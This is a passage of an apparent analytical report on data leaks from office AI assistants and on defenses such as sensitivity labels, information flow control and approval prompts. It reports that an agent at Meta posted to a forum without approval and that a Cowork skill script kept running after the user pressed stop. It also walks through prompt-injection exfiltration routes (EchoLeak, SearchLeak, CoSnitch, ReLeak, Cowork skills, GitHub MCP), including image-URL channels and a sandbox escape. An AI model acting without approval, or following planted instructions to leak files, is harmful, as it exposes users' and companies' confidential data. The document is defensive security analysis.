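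The sandbox attack is less encouraging for information flow control. HiStar protected its virus scanner by cutting it off from the network, and Microsoft had documented the same restriction for Copilot's code. The restriction was right, but the sandbox failed to enforce it. Labeling the data would not have helped if the same broken isolation were the only thing enforcing the label.

### Copilot Cowork and products from other companies

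Copilot Cowork asks for approval before it emails or messages other people, but not before it messages its own user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows why that exception is unsafe. In the attack it describes, the hostile instructions were in a skill, a file that a user adds to teach Cowork how to do a task. They made Cowork send the user a message with images from an outside site, and the image addresses contained download links for the user's files. Opening the message in Teams sent those links to the attacker, and anyone who has such a link can download the file.

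The user was allowed to read everything in this message, so a check on recipients would have passed it. The images needed a separate check. The links also show that a label must cover more than text copied from a document. A download link may contain none of the document's words, but it exposes the whole document, so it needs the same reader set as the document.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials and also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, which had resisted every Slack attack in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the model had reason to ignore instructions from strangers in the Slack tests, whereas a skill is supposed to contain instructions. PromptArmor describes the problem as a risk of the product's design, not a specific bug. It suggests that administrators block downloads of sensitive files, but employees could then open those files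 only in a browser, not in Word or Excel.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes an attack much closer to Drake's utility, the program with a hidden second function in Jordan's 1987 guide. A skill can include scripts, and the script in the demonstration produced the report the user wanted but also opened a channel to the attacker. Cowork's sandbox blocked network access, but a service outside it moved files in and out and would accept any web address. The script used that service to receive commands and return the results. The script kept running after the user pressed the stop button.

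The attacker's commands could call Outlook, SharePoint and other connected services without involving the model. A system that checked labels only when the model requested a tool would have missed these calls. It would have had to check labels before a call reached a service. PromptArmor reported the flaw on June 24, 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on August 19 that it had dealt with it. Rubrik Zero Labs describes ChatMate, another escape from a Copilot sandbox, which starts with a malicious document.

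Varonis also found a one-click leak, RovoBlast, in Atlassian's assistant, which can have access to Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 as well as Atlassian's own software for managing projects and documents. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reports flaws in the web browsers inside several programming assistants. In two of them, Microsoft's VS Code and OpenAI's Codex, a single file could expose everything on a developer's disk. Neither company had fixed its flaw when Zorz wrote on October 29.

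### Which label rules would have stopped them

One rule, the strict reader-set check, covers every case in the table. The last column lists what the software would have needed for the rule to work.

| Case | How the data left | What the rule needed |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Image in the answer, relayed by Teams | A check on images in answers that treats a relay as open to anyone |
| GitHub MCP server | Public pull request | The access list of each repository the agent had read |
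| SearchLeak | Image in an unfinished answer, relayed by Bing | The same check as for EchoLeak, before any of the answer reaches the browser |
| CoSnitch | Address of a web page that Copilot fetched | A check on page requests, with no exception for trusted contexts |
| ReLeak, image | Image in the answer, relayed by Bing | The same check as for EchoLeak |
| ReLeak, saved file | Link that background software followed | A label stored with the file, and background software that obeys it |
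| ReLeak, sandbox | Direct connection from running code | Isolation that actually holds |
| Cowork, message | Image in a message to the user | A check on images as well as recipients, and labels on download links |
| Cowork, sandbox | Web address given to a file service | Checks on the file service and on direct calls to mail and files |

The table relies partly on hindsight, because each entry in the last column comes from a route that somebody has already found. A company that adopted labels in 2024 might well have put checks on email and chat posts but overlooked images.

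Applying the rule to images would inconvenience users very little, since hardly anyone needs an assistant's answer to include a picture from an unknown site. Web searches are harder to give up. Suppose Dana's assistant has read a confidential steel contract and Dana asks whether prices have risen since. The search terms would carry the contract's label, so the strict rule would prevent the assistant from sending them to a search engine. The assistant could run the search in a fresh context that doesn't include the contract, but that context would also lack the grade of steel to look up unless Dana approved releasing that detail.

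### Listing every sink

Complete mediation requires someone to know every output channel, and an office assistant gains more channels with each release. Faisal observes that Copilot's abilities to show images, write files and run code each created a new way for data to get out.

A safer default is to refuse everything that nobody has classified, so that a new kind of document or tool can send nothing until an engineer has worked out where its data might go. If engineers forget a sink, users will then report a broken feature, whereas they probably wouldn't notice a leak. But engineers still have to treat any service that forwards requests as able to send data to anyone, and an approved list of web domains can hide that risk. Varonis advises companies to review their lists for such services.

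Designers can also remove sinks. If an assistant shows only plain text, with no images or active links, the browser has nothing to load. This would have closed the routes used by EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack without requiring labels, but not the routes through the pull request or the sandbox.

The other defense is to keep a stranger's text away from private data, which makes a missed sink less harmful. If a quarantined model reads an outside email in isolation, as FIDES allows, hostile instructions can't put the victim's other files into its answer. This would probably have helped against EchoLeak and ReLeak even if the image sink was left unguarded. It would not help against SearchLeak, where the stranger's text arrived as the user's own request, or against a script that calls the mail service directly.

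Finding new routes is also becoming easier. According to Antipov, the Cato researchers supervised AI agents that wrote test scenarios, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Varonis found part of CoSnitch by asking Copilot why the attack was impossible and learning of a hidden setting from its explanations. Microsoft can use the same methods on its own products before release, so they don't necessarily favor attackers. But they make a list of sinks a poor defense if it depends on nobody searching hard for sinks it missed.

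### How much the reports can prove

A single working demonstration disproves a promise such as "no outbound traffic". It doesn't show how often attackers succeed against ordinary companies, because the researchers chose the target and usually reported only the attacks that worked. PromptArmor did report its number of trials, but five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%.

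The absence of known victims is only partly reassuring, because these leaks were especially hard to detect. The hostile email in EchoLeak could include an instruction telling Copilot not to cite it, and Varonis says that CoSnitch's outgoing request looked the same as Copilot's request for any other page. Microsoft is better placed than outside researchers to check for victims, since its servers relayed the data in EchoLeak and in two of the ReLeak attacks. Its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is therefore stronger evidence than a researcher's statement that none are known. For ReLeak, the subheading of Faisal's article attributes to Microsoft the statement that no customers were affected, but the article itself, like Antipov's, attributes it to Cato, which says only that it knows of none.

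Copilot is an obvious target for researchers because it is widely used and has access to a great deal of company data, so the number of reports about it doesn't show that it is less safe than its competitors. An assistant with no published flaws may be well built, or nobody may have examined it closely.

Most of the discoverers also sell security products. Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim's own protection software, and Invariant Labs presents the GitHub attack as an early find by its automated scanner. Such companies benefit from dramatic names and high severity ratings. Varonis reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, while Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) gives Microsoft's score as 6.5 out of 10, or medium, partly because the victim had to click. There is little doubt that the flaws were real, because Microsoft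 fixed them, but claims about how common such attacks will become, or which product prevents them, deserve more suspicion.

These researchers also look for leaks that an attacker can cause, so they were less likely to find a bug like the Copilot email bug of February 2026, which needed no attacker.

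## Reports and surveys of oversharing inside organizations

Excess permission, the failure that let the trainee see the salary review, usually results from oversharing, meaning permissions broader than anyone intended. This failure involves no bug or attacker. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for organizations introducing Copilot. *From Oversharing to Optimization* (alexpozin, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, gives the example of someone who asks Copilot about the company's structure and receives confidential details of a coming reorganization.

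### How files end up open to everyone

*Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) attributes most internal oversharing to settings rather than malice. The creator of a SharePoint site may leave it open to the whole company, and the default sharing link may work for every employee unless the user picks a narrower option. Adding SharePoint's built-in group "Everyone except external users" to a folder, perhaps to avoid entering names one by one, opens the folder to the entire staff. A folder can also have different permissions from the site that contains it, so an owner who sees six members on the site may not realize that a folder inside is open to thousands.

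These mistakes did less damage when files were hard to find. The trainee who asked about engineers' pay would once have had to know that the salary review existed, or click through years of folders to reach it. Redmond (2026) says in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* that customers were relying more on obscurity than on planned protection when Copilot launched in 2023. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, told John that people built permission systems assuming that a curious colleague would give up if finding something took enough effort, but agents don't get tired. An assistant can also search by meaning, so the trainee doesn't need to know what the file is called.

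Obscurity has never reliably protected overshared files. Information Age reports that two students in New South Wales got into about 2,000 sensitive files belonging to the state's education department. The department's default permissions allowed sharing with all users, so staff who worked on documents with colleagues at their own school had unknowingly opened them to students and staff at every other school.

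### What auditors found

The best evidence comes from government auditors, who have no product to sell and can inspect the systems themselves. The US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2026) reviewed more than 18,000 SharePoint sites at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For 47% of them, nobody had reported a method of access control, and 52% lacked audit logs, which made it hard for administrators to check who had access. Sites with no reported method may still have sensible permissions, so the 47% figure doesn't measure how many sites were exposed. But TIGTA also found that restricted files ended up where users could open them after the IRS could not move its tool for detecting sensitive information to the online version of SharePoint.

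The problem also occurs outside Microsoft's software and with recently shared documents. GSA OIG's *Sensitive Information Exposed in GSA's Google Drive* (2025) warned the head of the General Services Administration, a US federal agency, that every user of the agency's Google Drive, including contractors, could open certain sensitive documents. According to Axios' *Sensitive docs made available to entire agency under Biden, Trump* (2025), somebody had shared one of the documents three weeks earlier. The agency said none of the material was classified.

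VA OIG (2025) concluded that the Department of Veterans Affairs lacked adequate controls to prevent, detect and correct wrong sharing permissions in Office 365. Under the department's guidance, the owners of each site and team were responsible for sharing correctly. FedScoop reports that the department's technology office had published instructions in 2024 for removing a SharePoint group that gave every user in the department access. VA OIG's recommendations included automated tools to find and correct improper sharing across the department.

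Computer Weekly's *WA auditor general flags weak Microsoft 365 security controls across state entities* describes weak settings at seven agencies in Western Australia, although that audit also covered identity management and threat prevention, among other things. All these bodies are public, and private companies may do better or worse. The audits show that excess permissions occur in large organizations with security staff and written policies, and that central guidance alone does not remove them.

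### What companies say in surveys

Surveys cover private companies too, but both of the recent ones have sponsors that sell tools for the problem. Syskit, a security governance firm, surveyed 327 people responsible for managing Microsoft 365 at US and UK organizations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports the results:

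| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Have deployed or piloted an AI tool on Microsoft 365 data | 76% |
| Thoroughly reviewed permissions and oversharing risk first | 43% |
| Have SharePoint sites open to all staff without restrictions | 41% |
| Have former employees' files that remain available to active users | 35% |
| Have files shared with "Everyone" | 33% |
| Say they know exactly who can access sensitive data | 83% |
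| Could give an auditor a complete access report within an hour | 4% |

If the respondents were a random sample, the 43% would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The wording of the questions matters more than this sampling error. Nearly every large company has a site that should be open to all staff, such as the one with the vacation policy, so the true share with at least one open site must be far above 41%. Respondents probably either counted only sites they thought should be closed or did not know about the rest.

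An hour is a short time to produce an access report, but 55% said they would need a day or longer. Many of those who claim to know exactly who can see sensitive data therefore probably have only a rough idea. Poireault also reports that 90% had experienced or suspected a security incident in the past two years linked to wrong settings or excess access, though only 39% had confirmed one. The question was not limited to incidents involving AI.

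In the other survey, by the Microsoft 365 security company CoreView, two-thirds of organizations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it could expose confidential data, according to *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026). Of these, 73% said they were worried that AI could bring up confidential information from inside the organization, or just under half of all respondents. Three-quarters of top executives reported ordering a delay, compared with 60% of managers, but Palmer gives no sample size, so it's hard to tell whether that difference is meaningful.

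A delay shows that security leaders distrust their own permissions, but it doesn't measure how many leaks occurred. It may also be short. Microsoft had sold more than 30 million Copilot licenses by the summer of 2026, according to Redmond, equal to about 6.75% of the number of Microsoft 365 users.

### The Meta incident

Bargury told John that Zenity had seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had access, but he did not name the companies. An incident at Meta in March 2026 at first appears to be a public example. The Information reported that an AI agent had exposed sensitive company and user data to employees without authorization.

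An engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the advice was flawed, and when an employee followed it, a large amount of data became visible to unauthorized engineers for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data. It also said that the data had not left the company, according to *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026).

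The agent's part in the exposure was bad advice, which an employee with enough authority to expose the data followed. A reader-set check on the agent's post would have blocked nothing, because the post contained no restricted data. The robustness condition that Myers and colleagues proposed for declassification fits better, since it forbids untrusted text to influence a release. But to enforce it, software would have had to detect that the employee's commands came from the agent's advice, and a label on a forum post is lost when a person reads the post and types commands based on it. A central rule on the data could have limited the damage only if that employee had no power to change the rule.

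The shortage of named cases is weak evidence that oversharing is rare. A trainee who learns what the engineers earn has little reason to tell the security team, and a company that finds out has little reason to publicize the incident.

### Sensitivity labels in office software

Microsoft 365 already has sensitivity labels, which are close to the labels of mandatory access control. Administrators define them in an ordered list, such as Public, General, Confidential and Highly Confidential. Each file or email can carry one label, which stays with it wherever someone saves it, as Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* explains. Some labels only mark a document, while others encrypt it so that only certain people can open it. Copilot may use the encrypted text only if the person asking has the right to copy it as well as view it.

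Employees often choose a file's label from the list that administrators write. To lower the label on an ordinary unencrypted file, a user must by default type a justification, but nobody has to approve the change. In Bell's terms, this is a form of weak tranquility in which almost everyone is authorized to change the label.

According to Microsoft, when Copilot creates a document from several labeled ones, the new document takes the highest-priority label and its protection settings. If the labels are plain levels of secrecy, this is Denning's join. If they stand for groups of readers, the rule can give access to the wrong people. For example, a Finance label might admit Dana and the director, while a higher-priority Personnel label admits Dana and Lee. A summary of a Finance document and a Personnel document would get the Personnel label, so Lee could read content from the Finance document.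 The join of the two reader sets would admit only Dana.

An administrator could add a label for each combination of readers, but the list would soon become too long to use. Microsoft warns that labels work noticeably less well when users have more than five main labels, or more than five sublabels under each. That limit allows about 25 choices, while a firm with thousands of shared folders may have hundreds of combinations of readers.

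Some data has no label to inherit. A label on a team or a SharePoint site does not pass to the items inside it, and Copilot does not recognize the labels that protect Teams chats. Microsoft says that if Copilot summarizes the channel messages of a team labeled Confidential, the summary will not show that label.

### Data loss prevention rules

Data loss prevention rules act on the labels, so an administrator can stop Copilot from processing anything marked Highly Confidential, whoever is asking. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, such a rule gives the assistant a lower clearance than its user and stops it from reading up. If the finance email carried that label, its text would never enter the context, and Dana's summary could not disclose the redundancies. But Dana also could not ask the assistant to help draft a private reply to the director.

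The rule leaves other gaps. Copilot may still list a blocked document among its sources, so an employee could learn a good deal from a title such as "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share", the file name in the comic sketch that opens John's article. Microsoft says the rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and the software does not scan files a user uploads with a prompt. A change to a rule can take four hours to reach Copilot. Microsoft has announced an extension of the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any storage location, according to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*.

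Channel Agent, Microsoft's assistant for Teams channels, is outside these rules. It checks whether the person asking may copy text from a protected file, but not whether everyone else in the channel may. It can therefore summarize a file for people who cannot open it, which is a wrong-recipient failure by design. Microsoft documents this behavior, and the product warns the person who asks.

### The Copilot bug CW1226324

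Microsoft extended the rule from files to emails between June and September 2025, according to itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025). On January 21, 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was drawing on emails labeled confidential even though the customers' rules forbade it.

In its February 3 advisory, CW1226324, Microsoft blamed a code error. The error affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was rolling out by February 10, which was 20 days after the first reports, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). On February 20, Microsoft said the fix had reached most affected environments, according to TechInformed. There is no public information on when the error began, how many organizations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

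Sent Items is an important folder because, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out, it presumably holds whole threads, including text that other people wrote. Office365ITPros thought the rule should have been easy to test there. After the fix, it ran its own test with a labeled email about an imaginary Project Bunny. Copilot replied that it had found an email on the subject but could not disclose the content.

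ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's reply that the bug gave nobody access to information they "weren’t already authorized to see". The company added that its access controls had remained intact, but that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, objects that the customers' rules governed what the AI could process, not what the user could read. Freestone also says Britain's National Health Service flagged the bug internally.

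The emails were in the user's own mailbox, and no report describes a colleague or outsider receiving one through the bug. But firms had set the rule to keep this text out of the assistant's context. Once a confidential draft is there, the assistant can include it in a routine summary that goes to the team, or follow a stranger's hidden instruction to send it outside the company. Microsoft's statement covers only the assistant showing the text to the mailbox's user, not these later disclosures.

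This is a clear case of a skipped rule, so better labels would not have helped. Microsoft has not explained how the check missed two folders, but a single check at the point where any text enters the context would be easier to test than separate checks for each source. Freestone, an executive at the data security company Kiteworks, wants a separate system to enforce the rules. Kiteworks sells such systems. A second check could have caught this bug if it had been applied to the emails and their labels before they reached the model.

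### Correcting the permissions

Excess permissions need a different remedy, because information flow control enforces permissions even when they are wrong. If every employee can open the salary review, the system would allow an email of its figures to all staff, and a filter at retrieval wouldn't block them either.

Before turning Copilot on, Microsoft therefore advises administrators to make new sharing links work only for named people, hide the "Everyone except external users" group from the sharing menu, find at least two owners for each site and archive unused sites. Reports then list the sites with the broadest sharing, and the owners decide which permissions are mistakes. According to Minasyan, a firm can begin with a pilot that gives a few users access to at most 100 popular, low-risk sites.

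This works only if there is an owner who has time to do it. In Syskit's survey, 47% of respondents named sites, teams and groups without an owner as a key concern. The owner may also be the person who set the permission wrongly, but an administrator with a list of 10,000 sites is unlikely to know which ones contain salary data.

Two central controls can protect a site while its owner reviews it. Restricted Content Discovery hides the site from Copilot and company-wide search, which once again makes its files hard to find, but it does not change who may open them. The trainee can still open the salary review by following a link or browsing to it, so the excess permission remains until the owner corrects it. Restricted Access Control limits the site to a chosen group and overrides any wider permission or link. It is a mandatory rule in the sense of Jordan's guide and corrects excess permission,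 but only for whole sites.

Central sensitivity labels could do the same for individual files. If the salary review were labeled for the personnel office only, the folder's broad access list would no longer matter. But someone still has to attach the label, and Microsoft warns that default labels and mandatory labeling can both lead to inaccurate labels when users lack training.

Software can apply labels automatically, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose a firm has a million files, 10,000 of them sensitive, and a detector that catches 95% of the sensitive files and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would label 9,500 sensitive files correctly, miss 500 and restrict 9,900 harmless ones, so more than half of its labels would be wrong. Real detectors may do much better on card numbers, which follow a fixed pattern, than on a memo about planned redundancies.

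New sites are easier to protect because the person who requests one generally knows what it is for. Microsoft suggests that firms with important data restrict access to a site when they create it. If the personnel office had started with a restricted site, nobody would have needed to recognize the salary review among a million other files years later.

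## Information flow control in released products

Sensitivity labels are an established part of Microsoft 365. Tracking labels through each step of an agent's work is much newer, and the versions Microsoft and GitHub have released are experimental, optional and aimed at developers. Their documentation is detailed enough to work out how these versions would have handled Dana's email.

### Agent Framework's security module

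On May 20, 2026, Microsoft announced that it had added its research system FIDES to Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. An attacker files a report containing instructions to read a file of secret settings and post its contents as a public comment. Reading the report makes the agent's context untrusted. The agent is still allowed to open the secret file, which makes the context private as well. The comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the comment.

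A tool can declare whether it may run in an untrusted context and the highest confidentiality level it accepts. Microsoft's guide to the module lists three levels: public, private and user identity. The research version could use reader sets instead. Three levels are enough to keep secrets off a public website, but they can't distinguish between colleagues. In Dana's case, the project plan and the finance email would both be private, and an internal email tool would accept private data, so the summary would go to the whole team. Raising the finance email to the top level would prevent this, but it would also stop Dana from discussing the redundancies with the director through the same tool.

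By default, the module blocks a call that breaks a limit. A developer can have it prompt the user instead, or turn enforcement off and only track the labels. Microsoft suggests starting with tracking only and turning enforcement on once false alarms are rare enough. Tracking would give a firm an easy way to measure label creep in its own work, which the simulations could only roughly estimate.

Microsoft acknowledges the module's limits. Once the agent has read one stranger's bug report, the rest of the run is untrusted, so the agent can no longer correct a typo in an unrelated file without approval. Microsoft is considering weakening labels when the software summarizes a long conversation. That would be safe only if the summary no longer depended on the untrusted text, but it usually does. Approval requests name the tool and the label that caused the problem, but they give an employee little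 information about what is in the message or where it came from.

The module was still changing in late 2026. According to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Microsoft's notes, version 1.25 in November made the module reject a call when a tool's policy is invalid and wait for the policy's approval before filling in hidden text. Version 1.26, a week later, tightened the treatment of saved conversations, whose messages might be restored without reliable labels, and added an option that Microsoft still calls experimental. These are ordinary repairs to new software, but they affect steps that a proof about the algorithm takes for granted. The module works only with Python. Microsoft has promised a version for .NET, its other main programming platform, but the notes for the three .NET releases in October and November don't mention one.

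### Tools that nobody labeled

At launch, Microsoft said that the module would treat unlabeled tools as trusted and public, the most permissive combination, and asked developers whether the default should be stricter. In the current guide, output from an unlabeled tool is instead treated as untrusted and public by default, which Microsoft describes as failing closed.

That is only partly true, because the new default protects against unlabeled tools that bring in a stranger's instructions but not against those that bring in secrets. If a developer connects a payroll database and forgets the label, the module will treat the salaries as public, and a tool limited to public data may send them anywhere. This is probably the more likely mistake for an assistant that works mainly with internal files. Developers can set the default to private, but the module will then block more calls.

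The guide is also inconsistent. According to one passage, an unlabeled tool's output takes the combined label of its inputs. Under that rule, a harmless question to the payroll database would produce an answer labeled trusted and public, as it would have at launch. Sinks have a similar problem. In Microsoft's example, the tool that reads files declares no limits and runs even though the context is untrusted. An email tool whose developer forgot to set limits might therefore run regardless of what the context contains.

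### Labels from GitHub

Microsoft and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, have also added labels to GitHub's MCP server. A developer has to turn them on with a setting. GitHub's code documentation on pkg.go.dev gives the rule for each kind of result, including these:

| What the agent reads | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | Untrusted | Public |
| File in a private repository | Trusted | Private |
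| Issue in a private repository | Untrusted | Private |
| Published release of a public project | Trusted | Public |
| Draft release of a public project | Trusted | Private |
| List of a public project's collaborators | Trusted | Private |

A file in a public repository is untrusted because outsiders can contribute to it through pull requests. The last two rows show that labeling data correctly takes a lot of knowledge of the product. A developer in a hurry might well mistakenly assume that everything in a public project is public.

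The label "private" stands for a set of readers, but the server does not send the list. When the agent is about to release something, the enforcement program checks GitHub for who is currently allowed to read the repository. This avoids relying on out-of-date copies of permissions, which are a problem for search indexes. The results of a search across several repositories get a single label, because the agent could copy any part of them once they are in its context.

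The server only supplies the labels, and another program has to act on them. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, can do this. According to Microsoft, an experimental flag makes it keep a context label and enforce policies for selected GitHub tools. The flag did not yet cover every tool or any other company's server, and it is unclear whether it has since become a standard feature. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026), a guide checked against the November release, recommends starting with the smallest workspace and permissions that fit the task. That limits what the agent can reach, but doesn't control what happens to data after the agent reads it.

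With the flag on, an agent that has read both a public issue and private code can't post to a public project, which would have prevented the 2025 attack through GitHub's server. Microsoft adds that an agent working only on private repositories can finish without interruption. But two private repositories may have different collaborators, and unless the program looks up who can read each one, the agent could copy a plan from one into the other.

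GitHub's other defenses don't need labels. Besides the scan for secrets, its server has cleaned up incoming content by default since December 2025 (GitHub, 2025). GitHub also added a lockdown mode that restricts text that untrusted contributors write in public repositories.

### Labeling other companies' tools

Most tools have no labels, so Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and adds labels. It supports some of the tools that agents use for Microsoft's mail and Teams. For every other tool, a developer has to describe the format of its results, write a function that labels them, and choose or write a policy. This is a lot of work for a firm with hundreds of tools.

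Microsoft proposes a shortcut that uses hints MCP tools can already carry, such as "read-only" or "open world" (the tool deals with outside parties). For instance, software could always allow a read-only tool that stays inside the firm, and label a tool's results private if it requires a login. However, Vaughan (2026) points out in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* that a tool with harmless-looking hints may still read passwords from local files. A local tool often needs no login, so the shortcut would not label those passwords private.

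The hints may also be wrong. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Many servers provide no hints. The protocol's rule is then to assume the worst about the tool, but not every program follows it.

A language model could label the tools instead. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The model sorted tools by what they do, such as spending or deleting, and Yan simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools but none with misleading descriptions, so an attacker who wrote such descriptions could cause more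 misses.

The Model Context Protocol had not adopted labels by March 2026. GitHub and OpenAI employees had written a proposal, SEP-1913, to mark the data that tools return, but Model Context Protocol still listed it as a draft that month. According to MCP Blog (2026), the proposal lets sensitivity rise during a session but never fall, as with a context label. Until the protocol has a standard, Microsoft and GitHub send labels in a general-purpose metadata field, which other programs ignore unless they are adapted to read it. A standard would not guarantee accurate labels, because each server would still describe its own data under the proposal, as DEV Community notes.

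OpenAI and Anthropic have released a different kind of control. As Yan describes them, Anthropic's Claude Code has rules that allow, forbid or require approval for particular tools, commands, folders and web domains, which companies can manage centrally, and OpenAI's Codex combines fixed policies and approval settings with a sandbox. Centrally managed rules are mandatory access control in Jordan's sense, but these apply to actions, so a rule that permits email to colleagues permits it whether the agent has read the project plan or the finance message.

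### The Teams policy

The gateway's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel does use reader sets. It works through three steps:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, look up the channel's members, and allow the message if all of them may read the text.
3. Otherwise, ask the user, listing the members who may not.

The code ends with a refusal, but it can get there only if some information is missing, such as the list of members.

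Microsoft justifies the first step with robust declassification, which stops exfiltration through prompt injection. The supplier's message would make the context untrusted, and the software would check the reader set before posting anything.

But this is the either-or rule again, and Microsoft does not defend its assumption that the user intended any release no attacker caused. If Dana's assistant had read only the plan and the finance email, the policy would let it mistakenly post the redundancies in the team's channel without checking who is there. If it had also read the supplier's email, which came from a stranger, the policy would have required it to look up the channel's members and ask Dana before posting.

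Robust declassification suits ordinary programs better than AI assistants. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes each release into the code, and a reviewer can judge it in advance. A language model decides what to include each time it writes a message, so nobody has reviewed the release beforehand. Its mistakes are also too common to ignore. In the deliberately hard office tests by Fu and colleagues, GPT-5 leaked something in over a quarter of cases with no attacker involved. In its own post, Microsoft advises designers to expect that an agent can do by mistake anything it can do at a user's request. By that standard, whoever writes the policy should expect that an assistant allowed to post to any channel will pick the wrong one at some point.

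The remedy is to check the readers first:

| Context | May every member read the text? | Published policy | Readers checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted | No | Allow | Ask |
| Untrusted | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Untrusted | No | Ask | Ask |

Only the second row, the wrong-recipient case, changes. The drawback is that the software asks more questions, including some when Dana does want to tell the team about the redundancies. The software could skip the question if Dana had personally selected the document and the channel, since the model would then have chosen neither.

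The third row has a smaller gap. If the team is allowed to read the supplier's message, hidden text in it could make the assistant post a false account number to the team. An outsider would then have put words into a message from Dana, even though no secret got out. Preventing this requires an integrity check as well as a reader check.

### People as the last check

Asking the user for approval helps only if the user rejects the requests that should be rejected. Microsoft argues that constant approval requests make people less vigilant, and presents labels as a way to ask less often.

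In August 2026, Yan tested three ways of asking users for permission with 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, 11 of which the task required. The other seven went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed the actions it classified as safe and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and private data.

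| | Approve everything | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points fewer than people who approved everything (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). Their gap with the model-review group was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

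Most of the rules postponed the decision, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 and "never" for only 16. When asked, users approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The clearest example is private data, where 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" even though the task never required any and "never" would not have hindered it. When the agent then asked to read private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups.

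This doesn't fit well with the argument that people will read requests carefully if they get fewer. The rule writers saw far fewer requests than the people asked to approve every action, and spent slightly longer on each, about nine seconds against eight, but approved more of the unrequested actions. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected. The study can't establish this, because the groups differed in several ways and the rule writers saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them. It was also too short to measure fatigue, which takes days or weeks of requests to develop, and nobody had real money or secrets at stake. Yan assigned the last recruits to the rule-writing group instead of at random, but the result was similar without them.

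In Yan's study, even people who saw every action approved 40% of those the task did not call for. The disclosure most like Dana's was a proposed public announcement that the user was traveling, which 21% of these people approved, as did 48% of the rule writers who were asked. A label check that asks the user for approval can therefore always ask when it should and still let many unnecessary actions through.

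Better requests might help. Yan's requests described each action, including any recipient, but did not point out that the action went beyond the task. A label-based request can name the people who would learn something new. Microsoft's Teams policy identifies them by account ID numbers, which would mean nothing to Dana unless the program showing the request turned them into names. It also doesn't mention the finance email, the one fact that would probably make Dana stop.

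Yan suggests turning repeated approvals into narrower standing rules, such as always allowing messages to a particular person. For office data, the rule would have to cover the document as well as the person, because a colleague who can see every project plan might not be allowed to read the finance email. An assistant that runs unattended has nobody to ask for approval, so the module's default of blocking the call is safer.
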